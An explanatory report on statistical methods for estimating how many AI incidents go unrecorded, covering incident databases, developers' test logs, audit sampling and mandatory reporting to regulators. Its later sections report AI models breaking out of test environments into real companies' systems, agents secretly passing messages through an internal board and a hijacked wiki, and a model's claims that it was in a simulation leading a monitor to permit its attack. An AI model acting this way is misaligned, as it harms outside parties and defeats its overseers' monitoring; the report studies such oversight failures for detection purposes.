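The real databases resemble this example. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes both the AIID and AIAAIC as drawing primarily on news and trade media. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) notes that AIAAIC and the OECD monitor index public reports similar to those in the AIID. Some incidents may also reach one database through another. *Whose Risks Count?* matched some records by AIID number, which suggests that entries in other databases cite the AIID.

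Aviation researchers decided against a two-list estimate for a similar reason. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) merges accident records from many countries, and the overlaps between its sources could in principle show what each one misses. But the compilations that would have served as a second list were already among those sources, so the lists weren't independent.

Recording how each incident came to light could help. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates unrecorded deaths from data that show which of several reporting systems recorded each incident. AI databases could add similar tags for lawsuits, regulators' findings, users' posts and company statements. But if editors learn of a lawsuit only when a newspaper covers it, the tag still depends on news coverage. An analyst would have to compile lawsuits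 from court records, including those that never made the news, and then check how many are in the AIID. Even that estimate would probably be too low, because lawsuits often attract coverage.

### Near misses, duplicates and composite stories

Other problems make a two-list estimate too high. The AIID includes near harms, which the OECD classes as hazards. *Whose Risks Count?* screened the OECD entries for actual harm but describes no such screening for the other two databases, so a near harm in the AIID may have no counterpart in the OECD data. The AIID has also added rules over time for accepting or rejecting reports.

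The OECD monitor may split one incident into several. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. Coverage of a lawsuit filed a year after a death can become a second incident this way. News about AI harm often arrives late. Among incidents in the pooled data where both dates are known, the databases' dates were a median of 117 days after the harm began, and more than 485 days after it for a quarter of incidents.

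*Whose Risks Count?* treats later lawsuits as part of the original incident, but its 45-day limit probably caused it to miss many such duplicates. It also told the language model to keep records separate when unsure, because a wrong merge erases an incident while a missed one only leaves a duplicate. That rule is sensible for a study of corporate disclosure, but in a two-list estimate, missed matches inflate the total. In the earlier example of lists with 200 and 150 events, adding 75 unmatched duplicates to the second list would raise the estimated total from 500 to 750.

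Some entries have the opposite problem and cover many incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found AIID entries that describe hundreds of instances of the same harm. The OECD monitor also contains composite stories that don't report any particular incident, such as articles about a general pattern. An analyst would have to break up or remove these entries before comparing the lists.

Shared sources lower the estimate, and missed matches raise it. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel, and the first is probably much larger because these databases depend so heavily on the press.

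### Harms that never become news

Mengesha and colleagues list six conditions for a harm to enter a public database. Someone must detect it, recognise that AI caused it and make a record that survives. The record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the harm must fit the database's scope. Their example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to pursue it, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern. Harms like this have almost no chance of appearing on any of the three lists, so the overlap between the lists can't reveal them.

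A company's own records might contain some of these harms, but its financial filings are a poor guide to what it knows. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose in their filings the risks that matter to investors. *Whose Risks Count?* compared these filings with 1,901 incidents and found that the companies had reported 33 of them, or 1.7%.

This isn't the share of incidents that companies record in their internal logs. A company can record an incident in detail without considering it important enough to report to investors. In one of the study's examples, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon's next annual filing mentioned no harm from AI, but someone at the company very likely recorded the accident. The 1,901 incidents were also already public, so they can't show how many incidents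 a company knows about that the public doesn't. And 6,771 of the 9,001 pooled incidents involve no company that files with the SEC. OpenAI doesn't file with the SEC, and the only company that does and is linked to more incidents is Alphabet, Google's parent.

Sean McGregor, who founded the AIID, argues that companies avoid documenting AI harms because people who sue them could obtain the documents. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he says that many instead collect "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports. Searching internal records for the word "incident" could therefore miss most of the relevant ones.

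The 1.7% is the share of incidents in the public database that also appear in filings. A count of all the AI incidents in those filings would make a two-list estimate possible. If the filings described 50 incidents, for example, the estimate would be 1,901 × 50 / 33, or about 2,900. But incidents that matter to investors are much more likely than others to make the news, so this would be another estimate of newsworthy incidents.

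### A mixture model for news articles

A mixture model could estimate how many incidents were reported in the news but are missing from the databases. The OECD's feed of about 1,000 AI events a day could provide the records. Events with an AIID entry would be labelled, and all others would be unlabelled. The mixing proportion α would be the share of unlabelled records that describe an incident. The estimate would exclude harms that no journalist covered.

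The OECD's own labels are unsuitable for this because language models assign them based on the text. A classifier given the same text could learn to reproduce the labels almost perfectly. It would then find hardly any unlabelled events that resemble the labelled ones, and the estimate of α would be near zero even if the language models had missed thousands of incidents. The AIID's labels are more suitable because they also depend on what its contributors happened to read. But contributors probably read more about some countries and topics than others, so the labelled incidents aren't a random sample either.

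Research on road accidents suggests a way to test such a model. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife--Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) uses other features of each crash to estimate how many animal collisions in police crash files are not marked as such. Since the true number is unknown, the researchers relabelled 25%, 50% or 75% of the confirmed animal collisions as ordinary crashes and checked whether the method could estimate how many they had relabelled. One could hide known AIID incidents in the same way. But if they were chosen at random, the test would only show that the model can find missing incidents that resemble the recorded ones, as with the relabelled self-harm visits in the insurance claims study.

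Separability is a bigger obstacle. Some stories that the AI Incident Database rejects sound much like incidents. One reported that small changes to street signs can fool machine learning algorithms, but nobody had exploited the weakness. Another warned that deepfakes endanger internet relationships without describing a specific case. If even the most incident-like kind of story were 1% as common among non-incidents as among incidents, the ceiling on α would be about one percentage point too high. With 1,000 events a day, that would raise the ceiling by around 3,650 nonexistent incidents a year, far more than the number of incidents the database adds.

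Reading a random sample would be simpler and more reliable. Anyone can read most news articles, unlike hospital charts or company logs. If 20 out of 2,000 randomly chosen AI events without an AIID entry were incidents, the estimated share would be 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.6% to 1.5%. Language models could do much of the reading if people checked a random sample of their work. In *Whose Risks Count?*, a model's labels for 100 incidents agreed closely with a human coder's (κ = 0.92), though the task was to classify incidents, not to find them.

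### Whether trends survive when totals don't

Mengesha and colleagues accept that the databases miss most harms but argue that the databases can still help show trends. If the true totals in two years are H₁ and H₂, and a database captures the same share s of incidents in each year, it records sH₁ and sH₂ incidents. The ratio of the second count to the first is H₂ / H₁, whatever s is. To find out whether AI systems have become more harmful, one then compares the change in harm with the change in exposure.

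As their main example, the researchers estimated in how many conversations a year a US user seeks support from a chatbot over self-harm or suicidal thoughts and the chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them. They used a language model to search the AIID for matching entries and estimate how many instances of the harm each one covered. They also searched the OECD monitor and made a separate estimate from data on chatbot use.

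| Basis of the count | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID, matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| AIID, instances of harm in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | at least 5,000-fold |
| AIID, individual people only | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 | 10-fold |
| OECD monitor, individual cases without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |
| Estimate from data on chatbot use | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |

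Two AIID entries account for almost the entire jump to over 10,000. One covers a statement by OpenAI about how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal thinking. The other covers an assessment of chatbot characters that appeared to promote suicide and other harms on several platforms. Conversations like those OpenAI described had presumably been going on for some time before the company published a number, so its statement didn't mean that they had suddenly become thousands of times more common.

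Mengesha and colleagues use these counts as a lower bound, not as the basis for their trend, and note that the counts point in the same direction as the main estimate. This agreement is weak support, because any count has a fair chance of rising. If each count had captured a stable share of the harm, all of them would have risen by a factor of about 1.7, apart from chance. The increases for individual cases are compatible with this because the numbers are so small. But an increase as large as the one in the AIID's matching entries, from 2 to 12, would occur only about 6% of the time if the share were stable (an illustrative calculation), so coverage of the subject may well have grown faster than the harm.

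The main estimate also assumes that the share of users showing signs of suicidal risk stayed constant. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this share to all chatbots in both years, so the rise in their exposure estimate from 4 million to 12 million conversations can only reflect growth in the number of users. They inferred from OpenAI's test results that the share of undesired responses was about 60% up to July 2025 and had fallen to 8% by the end of the year. Harm rose 1.7-fold while exposure rose 3-fold, so harm per conversation fell by almost half. After allowing for errors of up to a factor of two, the researchers put a weight of 59% on this conclusion and 32% on the data being too uncertain to classify.

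Most of this trend therefore comes from one company's figures, and little of it comes from the news databases. The trend could be wrong if users of other chatbots behave differently, or if people became more likely to discuss suicide with a chatbot between 2024 and 2025.

### Evidence that reporting shifts

The OECD monitor switched to language models in November 2024. Its earlier method, described on an archived page of the OECD site, used older machine learning techniques, including a score for how negative an article sounded. The OECD has been reclassifying its older entries with the new method, but until it finishes, differences between 2024 and 2025 may partly result from the switch.

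The AIID has been growing faster. It had 551 incidents in July 2023, according to *AI for All* (2024), and 657 in May 2024, an increase of about 11 a month. The *AI Incident Roundup* lists 101 new entries for August to October 2025, or 34 a month (Atherton, 2025), and 148 for May to July 2026, or 49 a month (Atherton, 2026). AI use also grew rapidly over these years, so part of the increase surely reflects a rise in actual incidents. But named contributors have made 84% of submissions, about 40 each on average, so a few prolific contributors could change the count noticeably by joining or leaving.

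Attention to a subject can also change quickly. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* reports that the Guardian published an article on deepfake fraud four days after an AIID blog post called it "a default business model". Such articles may lead readers to submit more cases. The same study found that AIID entries on deepfakes surged in 2023, but after it adjusted for the availability of deepfake software and for Google searches, the rise began in March 2022. The choice of adjustment can therefore move the apparent start of a trend by about a year.

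Mandatory reporting can change over time too. Mengesha and colleagues also applied their method to crashes of self-driving cars reported to NHTSA. Reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so reports per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The team rates its confidence in the crash counts as high, but NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes in June 2025, which would have lowered the count even if the cars hadn't changed. In an illustrative calculation, the new rule would need to have removed about 740 reports in half a year to explain the entire drop in the rate, so it probably explains only part of it.

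The trend argument works best over short periods, for one kind of incident and with no change in the rules. Even then, the true change must exceed any likely drift in reporting. If the number of incidents rises by 50% while the capture fraction falls from 10% to 6%, the database records 10% fewer incidents. Press and mandatory records in California give little reason to assume that drift is small, since the number of press incidents didn't fall when collisions on the state's list dropped by more than half.

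### Estimates published so far

No published study appears to have used overlapping lists, a mixture model, a model of undercounted series or an audit sample to estimate how many AI incidents these databases miss. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 1993 paper on capture-recapture in epidemiology but don't use the method. *Scheming in the wild*, the collection of public posts about deceptive AI behaviour, gives no estimate either, though it notes that some users may not recognise such behaviour and that confidentiality can prevent professional developers from sharing transcripts.

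The closest thing to such an estimate is the figure of 4 million harmful chatbot conversations in 2025. If that figure is right, the AIID's 12 matching entries correspond to three in every million conversations. If each entry counts for all the instances it describes, the capture fraction is between 0.25% and 2.8%. Both calculations are illustrative and use the same data, but their results differ by a factor of 800 or more because one counts entries and the other counts the conversations they describe.

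## Incidents hidden in an AI developer's own logs

AI developers store transcripts of their models' work, including the many sessions in which nothing goes wrong. Both the mixture model and the audit sample need records of these uneventful sessions, which the incident databases lack, so a developer's logs are the most promising place to try these methods on AI. The developer can also measure exposure by counting the sessions. But in 2026 several models entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and most of these incidents went unnoticed in the logs for months.

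### How the 2026 break-ins came to light

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its test logs and within a day found three break-ins, the earliest from April. All three happened in tests from Irregular, a company that assesses models' hacking abilities for AI developers. The internet connection in those tests was open by mistake.

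Anthropic informed Irregular on July 27. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also entered a real website (OpenAI, 2026). *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular informed the other affected developers, Google and Meta, in late July. A single search at Anthropic therefore probably exposed the cases at all four companies.

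| Developer of the model | Date | Who noticed | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | April or later | Anthropic, searching old logs in July | Up to three months |
| Anthropic, a fourth incident | January | Anthropic, preparing transcripts for METR in August | About seven months |
| Google, Meta and OpenAI, in Irregular's tests | May | Irregular, in late July | About two months |
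| Anthropic and OpenAI, in a UK government test | July 25 or later | The testers, on July 28 | Up to three days |

The month for Meta and OpenAI comes from Constantin. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't detected anything, so their own incident reports would have been no help.

The UK test was the exception. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was monitoring network traffic while the models worked. It noticed unusual data transfers within three days and contained the activity about an hour later.

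A company can know about an incident for some time before the public does. Google thought the break-ins didn't require public disclosure, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026). It confirmed them in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Meta confirmed its case on August 5 and promised a full account once it had finished investigating (Fortune, 2026). An outsider who relied on public databases would have found none of these cases before July.

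Organizations count incidents differently. Anthropic counts seven sessions as four incidents because four of the sessions, all from one test, attacked the same company. UK AISI ran one challenge 122 times and counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular describes all the disclosures about its tests as a single underlying issue and explains that models from several customers attacked the same real website, whose name matched that of a fictional target. Adding up the developers' counts would therefore count that victim several times. The calculations below count sessions with at least one break-in, which avoids most of these problems within one developer's logs.

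Rates vary widely even when incidents are counted per run. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July search contained a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. In the UK test, 10 of 122 runs contained an unsanctioned action, or about 1 in 12. The institute counted actions that fell short of a break-in, and it had deliberately given the models internet access. Before comparing developers, an analyst would need to know how many runs had internet access, because a model without it can't break into an outside system.

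### Treating sessions like patients' records

To apply the method from the veterans study, a developer would treat sessions with a confirmed break-in as labelled and all others as unlabelled. The mixing proportion α would be the share of unlabelled sessions that contain a missed break-in. Features could include the model version, session length, the addresses contacted during the session, and what the model wrote about its situation. As in PULSNAR, a classifier would reduce these features to a score, and the smallest ratio of f_u to f_p would be an upper bound on α.

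Anthropic has published enough figures to try a crude version of this. After discovering the January incident, it searched roughly 481 million transcripts from its tests, training runs and other work. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

All the labelled incidents are therefore in a group that makes up 1.9% of the transcripts. In this illustrative calculation, the ceiling on α is 1.9% / 100%, which allows 9.2 million hidden incidents. That ceiling is correct but too high to be useful. A ceiling of 100 would require a combination of features that all the known incidents share and only about 100 other sessions have. A person could read those 100 sessions, so the mixture model would add nothing.

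The difficulty is that the events are so rare. In the veterans' records, α was probably several percent, so a small overlap between events and non-events had a limited effect on the estimate. If just one ordinary session in a million looked exactly like a break-in, the ceiling for 481 million transcripts would be 481 incidents too high. Cybersecurity tests contain far more lookalikes than that, because the developer has asked the model to attack something. Irregular points out that most classifiers also flag the legitimate activity in these tests.

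The labelled group is also tiny. Anthropic's seven sessions represent four incidents, all from one company's tests. PULSNAR would have to divide them into clusters, most containing a single incident.

### Monitors that depend on what the model writes

If monitors find most of the known incidents, the labelled group will mainly contain incidents that are easy for monitors to find. Anthropic later tested this by running its monitors on the first three incidents. One of the monitors was an offline monitor, a language model that reads transcripts after a session and looks for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour.

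The offline monitor flagged about half of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during its attack, but only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions in the incident Anthropic considers most worrying. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as a reason to permit the activity. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the flag rate rose to about 50%.

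The monitor would have flagged the third incident, which involved an internal research model. But Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed that one too if the model hadn't recognised the harm and written about it.

The chance that an incident in these logs is labelled therefore depends on how the AI model describes its own actions, much as a self-harm code depends on what a doctor writes about an overdose. Incidents that the AI model explains as harmless would be underrepresented among the labelled sessions. This violates the assumption of selection completely at random, so the mixture model would underestimate α for the same reason that it missed veterans whose self-harm appeared only in the notes.

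Some incidents may be unlike any labelled example. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved one model working alone. In the Hugging Face case, according to Fortune, OpenAI's researchers later discovered that the models had used an internal message board to help each other without the company's knowledge. A classifier trained on Anthropic's incidents would have had no examples of cooperation between agents. Anthropic's large search also began with signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed an agent that damaged something on an internal network.

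### A new model changes both the events and the detection

Hospitals occasionally change their coding rules, but AI developers release new models several times a year. Anthropic built simulated tests based on the incidents and ran several models on them.

| | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one severely harmful action in a simulated hacking test | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempt to leave the test environment in other tasks | 59% | 15% | 0% |

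Anthropic warns against reading too much into the exact percentages, partly because the program running the hacking test tried to provoke bad behaviour. Still, an incident rate from the months when Mythos 5 was in use would be a poor guide to the rate in later months.

The chance of detecting an incident also changes between models. A classifier that decides whether to block risky actions in one of Anthropic's coding products would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the real incident, 55% of Opus 4.7's, and 7% of the internal model's. If a new model broke into outside systems ten times as often as the old one, but its reasoning made the monitor a tenth as likely to flag each break-in, the number of flagged incidents would stay the same. As in the Poisson model, only the product of λ and p is identifiable.

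Developers have an advantage over hospitals because they can run today's monitor on the stored transcripts of every earlier model. This removes any trend caused by changes in the monitor, but not trends caused by changes in how the models write.

A developer might try to enlarge the labelled group by staging incidents in simulations, but this works only if models behave and reason there as they would in a real incident. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended). In Anthropic's simulated hacking test, Mythos 5 described at least part of the situation as fake in its reasoning whenever it took a severely harmful action. The transcripts from the simulation and the real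 incident would look similar, even though that belief was correct in the first and wrong in the second.

Staged incidents may therefore resemble real incidents in which a model mistakes its surroundings for a test. They would be a much worse guide to incidents in which it correctly identifies its target as real. If a model identifies its situation as a possible test in nearly every test session, that signal can't help a classifier pick out the few sessions that went wrong.

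The institute had already examined the wider problem in *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based on 25 expert interviews and a literature review. The report covers how audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations afterwards may all become harder. An estimate of missed incidents relies on the last two, since monitors supply the labelled sessions and investigators decide which of them contained real incidents.

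### When a random sample contains no incidents

A random audit sample doesn't depend on which incidents the monitors find. Break-ins are rare, so the reviewers will most likely find none, but that would still put an upper limit on the rate.

Suppose that a share r of all sessions contain an incident. The probability that n randomly chosen sessions contain none is

(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn)

Setting this equal to 5% gives rn = 3.0, so the 95% upper limit on r is about 3 / n. If the rate were any higher, the reviewers would have had less than a 5% chance of finding nothing. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, they need to read about 30,000 sessions without finding an incident.

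Irregular estimates the break-ins occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, so 30,000 sessions is the right order of magnitude for a test environment. Anthropic's seven sessions each contained 10 to 34 hours of the model's work, and Irregular says the break-ins usually came late, after hundreds of steps. If a reviewer needed an hour per session, reviewing 30,000 sessions would take one person about 15 years.

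The limit can also look more reassuring than it is, because a rate of 1 in 10,000 among Anthropic's 481 million transcripts would be 48,100 incidents. Ruling out more than 100 incidents would require reviewing nearly 15 million transcripts.

These figures hold only if the reviewers recognise every incident. If they recognise only a share s, the limit becomes 3 / (sn). For example, reviewers who miss half the incidents and find none in 30,000 sessions can rule out only rates above 1 in 5,000.

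The sample also covers only the sessions on the list it was drawn from. Anthropic's July list left out the January incident because the company had relied on an AI agent's search that missed some transcripts. A random sample from that list could not have included the incident. An incomplete list is harder to correct than a small sample, because the sample doesn't show that anything is missing.

Anthropic has already used a weighted sample of its training logs to estimate how often models justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that their surroundings were simulated. The researchers sampled training episodes from families of similar tasks, had the episodes graded, and weighted the results by the number of episodes in each family. They estimated that the behaviour occurred in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, or 1 in 4,000. The study measured a behaviour in training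 rather than missed incidents, but the same design would work for incidents.

The grading is the weak point. If the grader wrongly marked 1 episode in 10,000, for example, false alarms would make up 40% of the 0.025%.

### Correcting a detector's count for its errors

Developers can run an automated detector on every session, which seems to avoid sampling. The detector will raise some false alarms and miss some incidents. If both error rates are known, the Rogan-Gladen correction, a standard formula from epidemiology, can estimate the true number of incidents.

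Let N be the number of sessions and T the number with an incident. The detector's sensitivity, s, is the share of incidents it flags, and its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of other sessions it flags. The expected number of flags, F, is

F = sT + f(N − T)

Solving for T gives

T = (F − fN) / (s − f)

In an invented example, a million sessions include 100 incidents. The detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It flags 90 of the incidents and about 1,000 of the other sessions, about 1,090 in all. The formula then gives (1,090 − 1,000) / 0.899, or 100.

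This works because the analyst knows the false-alarm rate exactly. The next table shows what happens if they know it only to within a tenth.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Expected false alarms | Estimated incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 900 | 211 |
| 0.10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.11% | 1,100 | 0 |

In the last row the formula gives a negative number, so false alarms alone could explain all the flags. The data are therefore compatible with anything from zero to about 210 incidents. Even if the false-alarm rate were known exactly, chance variation in the number of false alarms could move the estimate by about 70 in either direction.

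Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 10% of its true value would take about 400 false alarms, and so about 400,000 sessions already known to be free of incidents. The rate would also have to stay the same when the developer released a new model or introduced a new kind of task.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is optimistic for cybersecurity tests. Anthropic ran the cyber classifiers that protect its released models on three of the incidents, and they flagged more than 40% of the steps in each transcript, including many from before the model had reached the internet. The classifiers also reacted to the test instructions alone, so they would probably flag nearly every test of this kind, and Anthropic doesn't use them there for that reason. The first scan in Anthropic's large search flagged 1.9% of transcripts. If the false-alarm rate were that high, a million sessions would produce 19,000 false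 alarms, and a 10% error in estimating the rate would change the count by 1,900 sessions, which is 19 times the number of incidents in the example.

Reading the flagged sessions is much easier. Reviewers who read all 1,090 would find the 90 real incidents and discard the rest. The analyst could then estimate the total number of incidents by dividing 90 by the sensitivity, without knowing the false-alarm rate.

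The flagged sessions contain no information about sensitivity, and known incidents provide very little. Anthropic's offline monitor would have caught two of the three incidents it was tested on. With so few cases, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 9% to 99%. As an illustration, if the monitor had caught 90 confirmed incidents, the total could be between 91 and about 950. The calculation also assumes that the three incidents are a random sample of all incidents, which they almost certainly aren't.

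### Reading more of the suspicious sessions

Reviewers can combine the two approaches by reading every flagged session and a random sample of the others, then weighting each finding by its chance of selection, as in the chart audits. The table compares two ways to allocate 30,000 reviews among the million sessions in the example.

| Sessions read | Incidents found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
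|---|---|---|
| 30,000 at random | 3 | 57 |
| All 1,090 flagged and 28,910 of the others | 90 | 18 |

Both designs give the correct total of 100 on average. The second is about three times as precise, because it finds the 90 flagged incidents with certainty and estimates only the 10 that the detector missed.

Those 10 incidents among the unflagged sessions are still hard to estimate. Each unflagged session in the sample stands for about 35, and three times out of four the sample will contain no incident. The estimate is then 90, though by the 3 / n rule the unflagged sessions could contain up to 104 more, for a total of 194. If the sample contains one incident, the estimate rises to 125. The clinicians' check of the insurance claims had the same weakness, but worse.

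A better detector would make the estimate more precise on average, but it would hardly change the upper limit when the sample contains no incidents. That limit depends on how many unflagged sessions the reviewers read. They would have to read about 300,000 of them to lower the limit from 104 to 10.

AI reviewers make such numbers feasible. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts for Anthropic within weeks. But the reviewer's sensitivity matters, and a language model that reads another model's reasoning may be misled by the same false explanation that misled the offline monitor. Anthropic could check this by having people read a random sample of the transcripts Claude cleared, and by showing Claude some transcripts without the reviewed model's reasoning.

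It would also help to choose the suspicious group using evidence other than the model's account of itself. The UK testers noticed their incident because of unusual data transfers. Network traffic records show whether a session contacted an outside address, even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation. A developer could read most sessions with unexpected outside connections, fewer of the long sessions without any, and a small random sample of everything else. Every session would still have some chance of being selected, which the weighting requires.

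The 472 million transcripts that Anthropic's first scan set aside should be in the last group. A random sample of 30,000 of them would show little about break-ins into outside systems, because those would need an internet connection. It might show whether the scan missed signs of a connection, and whether other kinds of incident are common enough to justify a separate search.

### What outside assessors could examine

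Ideally, someone other than the developer would draw the sample, since a developer has reasons to prefer a low number. Outside evaluators have begun to get the access this requires. METR signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the break-ins for an initial eight weeks, with the option to extend. METR can read transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

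Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. It compares them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

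If this access covers the stored logs, the assessors could first check whether the list of transcripts is complete, for example by comparing it with records of computer use or with a testing company's own list of runs. Anthropic's July search failed at this step, and nobody outside the company could have noticed. The assessors could then set the selection probabilities themselves, read a sample of unflagged sessions, and report how many incidents the monitors had missed.

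They could also search for incidents without seeing the developer's list, and use the overlap between the two searches for a capture-recapture estimate. This would work only for new incidents, because METR already knows about Anthropic's four. Both searches would rely on the same transcripts, so the estimate would leave out incidents that are hard for anyone to recognise in a transcript. It would still be useful for judging how thorough the developer's search had been, but it wouldn't give the total number of incidents.

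Six assessors who each read one session an hour for eight 40-hour weeks would get through 1,920 sessions. By the 3 / n rule, finding no incidents in them would rule out only a rate above about 1 in 640. The assessors would therefore have to use AI reviewers and spend much of their own time checking the reviewers' work. They would need to be especially careful if they used the developer's model to review its own transcripts.

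The agreed scope of an assessment could also exclude some of the logs. An assessor who is allowed to examine only cybersecurity tests can't estimate the number of incidents in training runs or in the company's everyday use of agents. Some evidence is on the systems of testing companies, customers and victims rather than the developer's. The break-ins happened in environments that Irregular had built, so its network records might show connections that the transcripts don't.

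The assessors can still publish an estimate despite redactions, because it requires only how many sessions are in each group, how many of them the assessors read, and how many incidents they found. But if a developer treated the number of sessions as confidential, the assessors could publish only a rate, not a total, and nobody else could work out how many incidents it represents.

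## Reports of AI incidents to regulators

An outside assessor can read a developer's logs only if the developer agrees, but a law can force the developer to report its incidents. The European Union and California already require this of the companies that build the most capable AI models, and New York will starting in 2027. The reports go into government files that outsiders can't read, and no authority appears to have published a count of them. The requirements are new and still changing, which makes it hard to estimate what the files are missing.

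### Who has to report what

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. One, in Article 55, applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's body for such models. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

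A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and other developers have signed, sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Developers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The reports must cover the timeline, the harm, the model's role and the root cause.

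Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened. The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*).

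The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force on July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for systems built into products (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). This second reporting duty is in Chapter IX (European Commission, *Article 73*), so it wasn't formally postponed. However, the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are in Chapter III, so few providers are likely to report before the end of 2027.

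In the United States, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The definition has four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

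| | Reports go to | Deadline | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code | No duty to publish |
| EU, high-risk systems | National authorities | 15 days at most | No duty to publish |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, from 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No duty to publish individual reports |

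California's summary could provide the first official count, but the count may be very small, since a developer could go years without an incident that fits the state's definition. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody is required to combine the reports that reach different parts of the EU system.

### Three incidents and one or two reports

The press has reported some of the AI Office's dealings with OpenAI, and even these accounts disagree about what is in the file.

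The clearest case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI notified the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (September 2026). In the second case, in the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. In the third, outside security researchers found that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May, and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the attempt.

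| Incident | Who first made it public | Reported to the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim | Yes |
| German wiki | Outside researchers | Accounts conflict |
| RubyGems | Outside researchers | Not by September 18 |

TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that a Commission spokesman confirmed OpenAI had filed a report on the wiki incident. Euractiv says OpenAI did not report that incident. In The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), the same spokesman mentions "an incident report from OpenAI" without specifying which incident. He may have meant the Hugging Face report, and some journalists may have misunderstood him. The Commission has not published anything that would settle the question.

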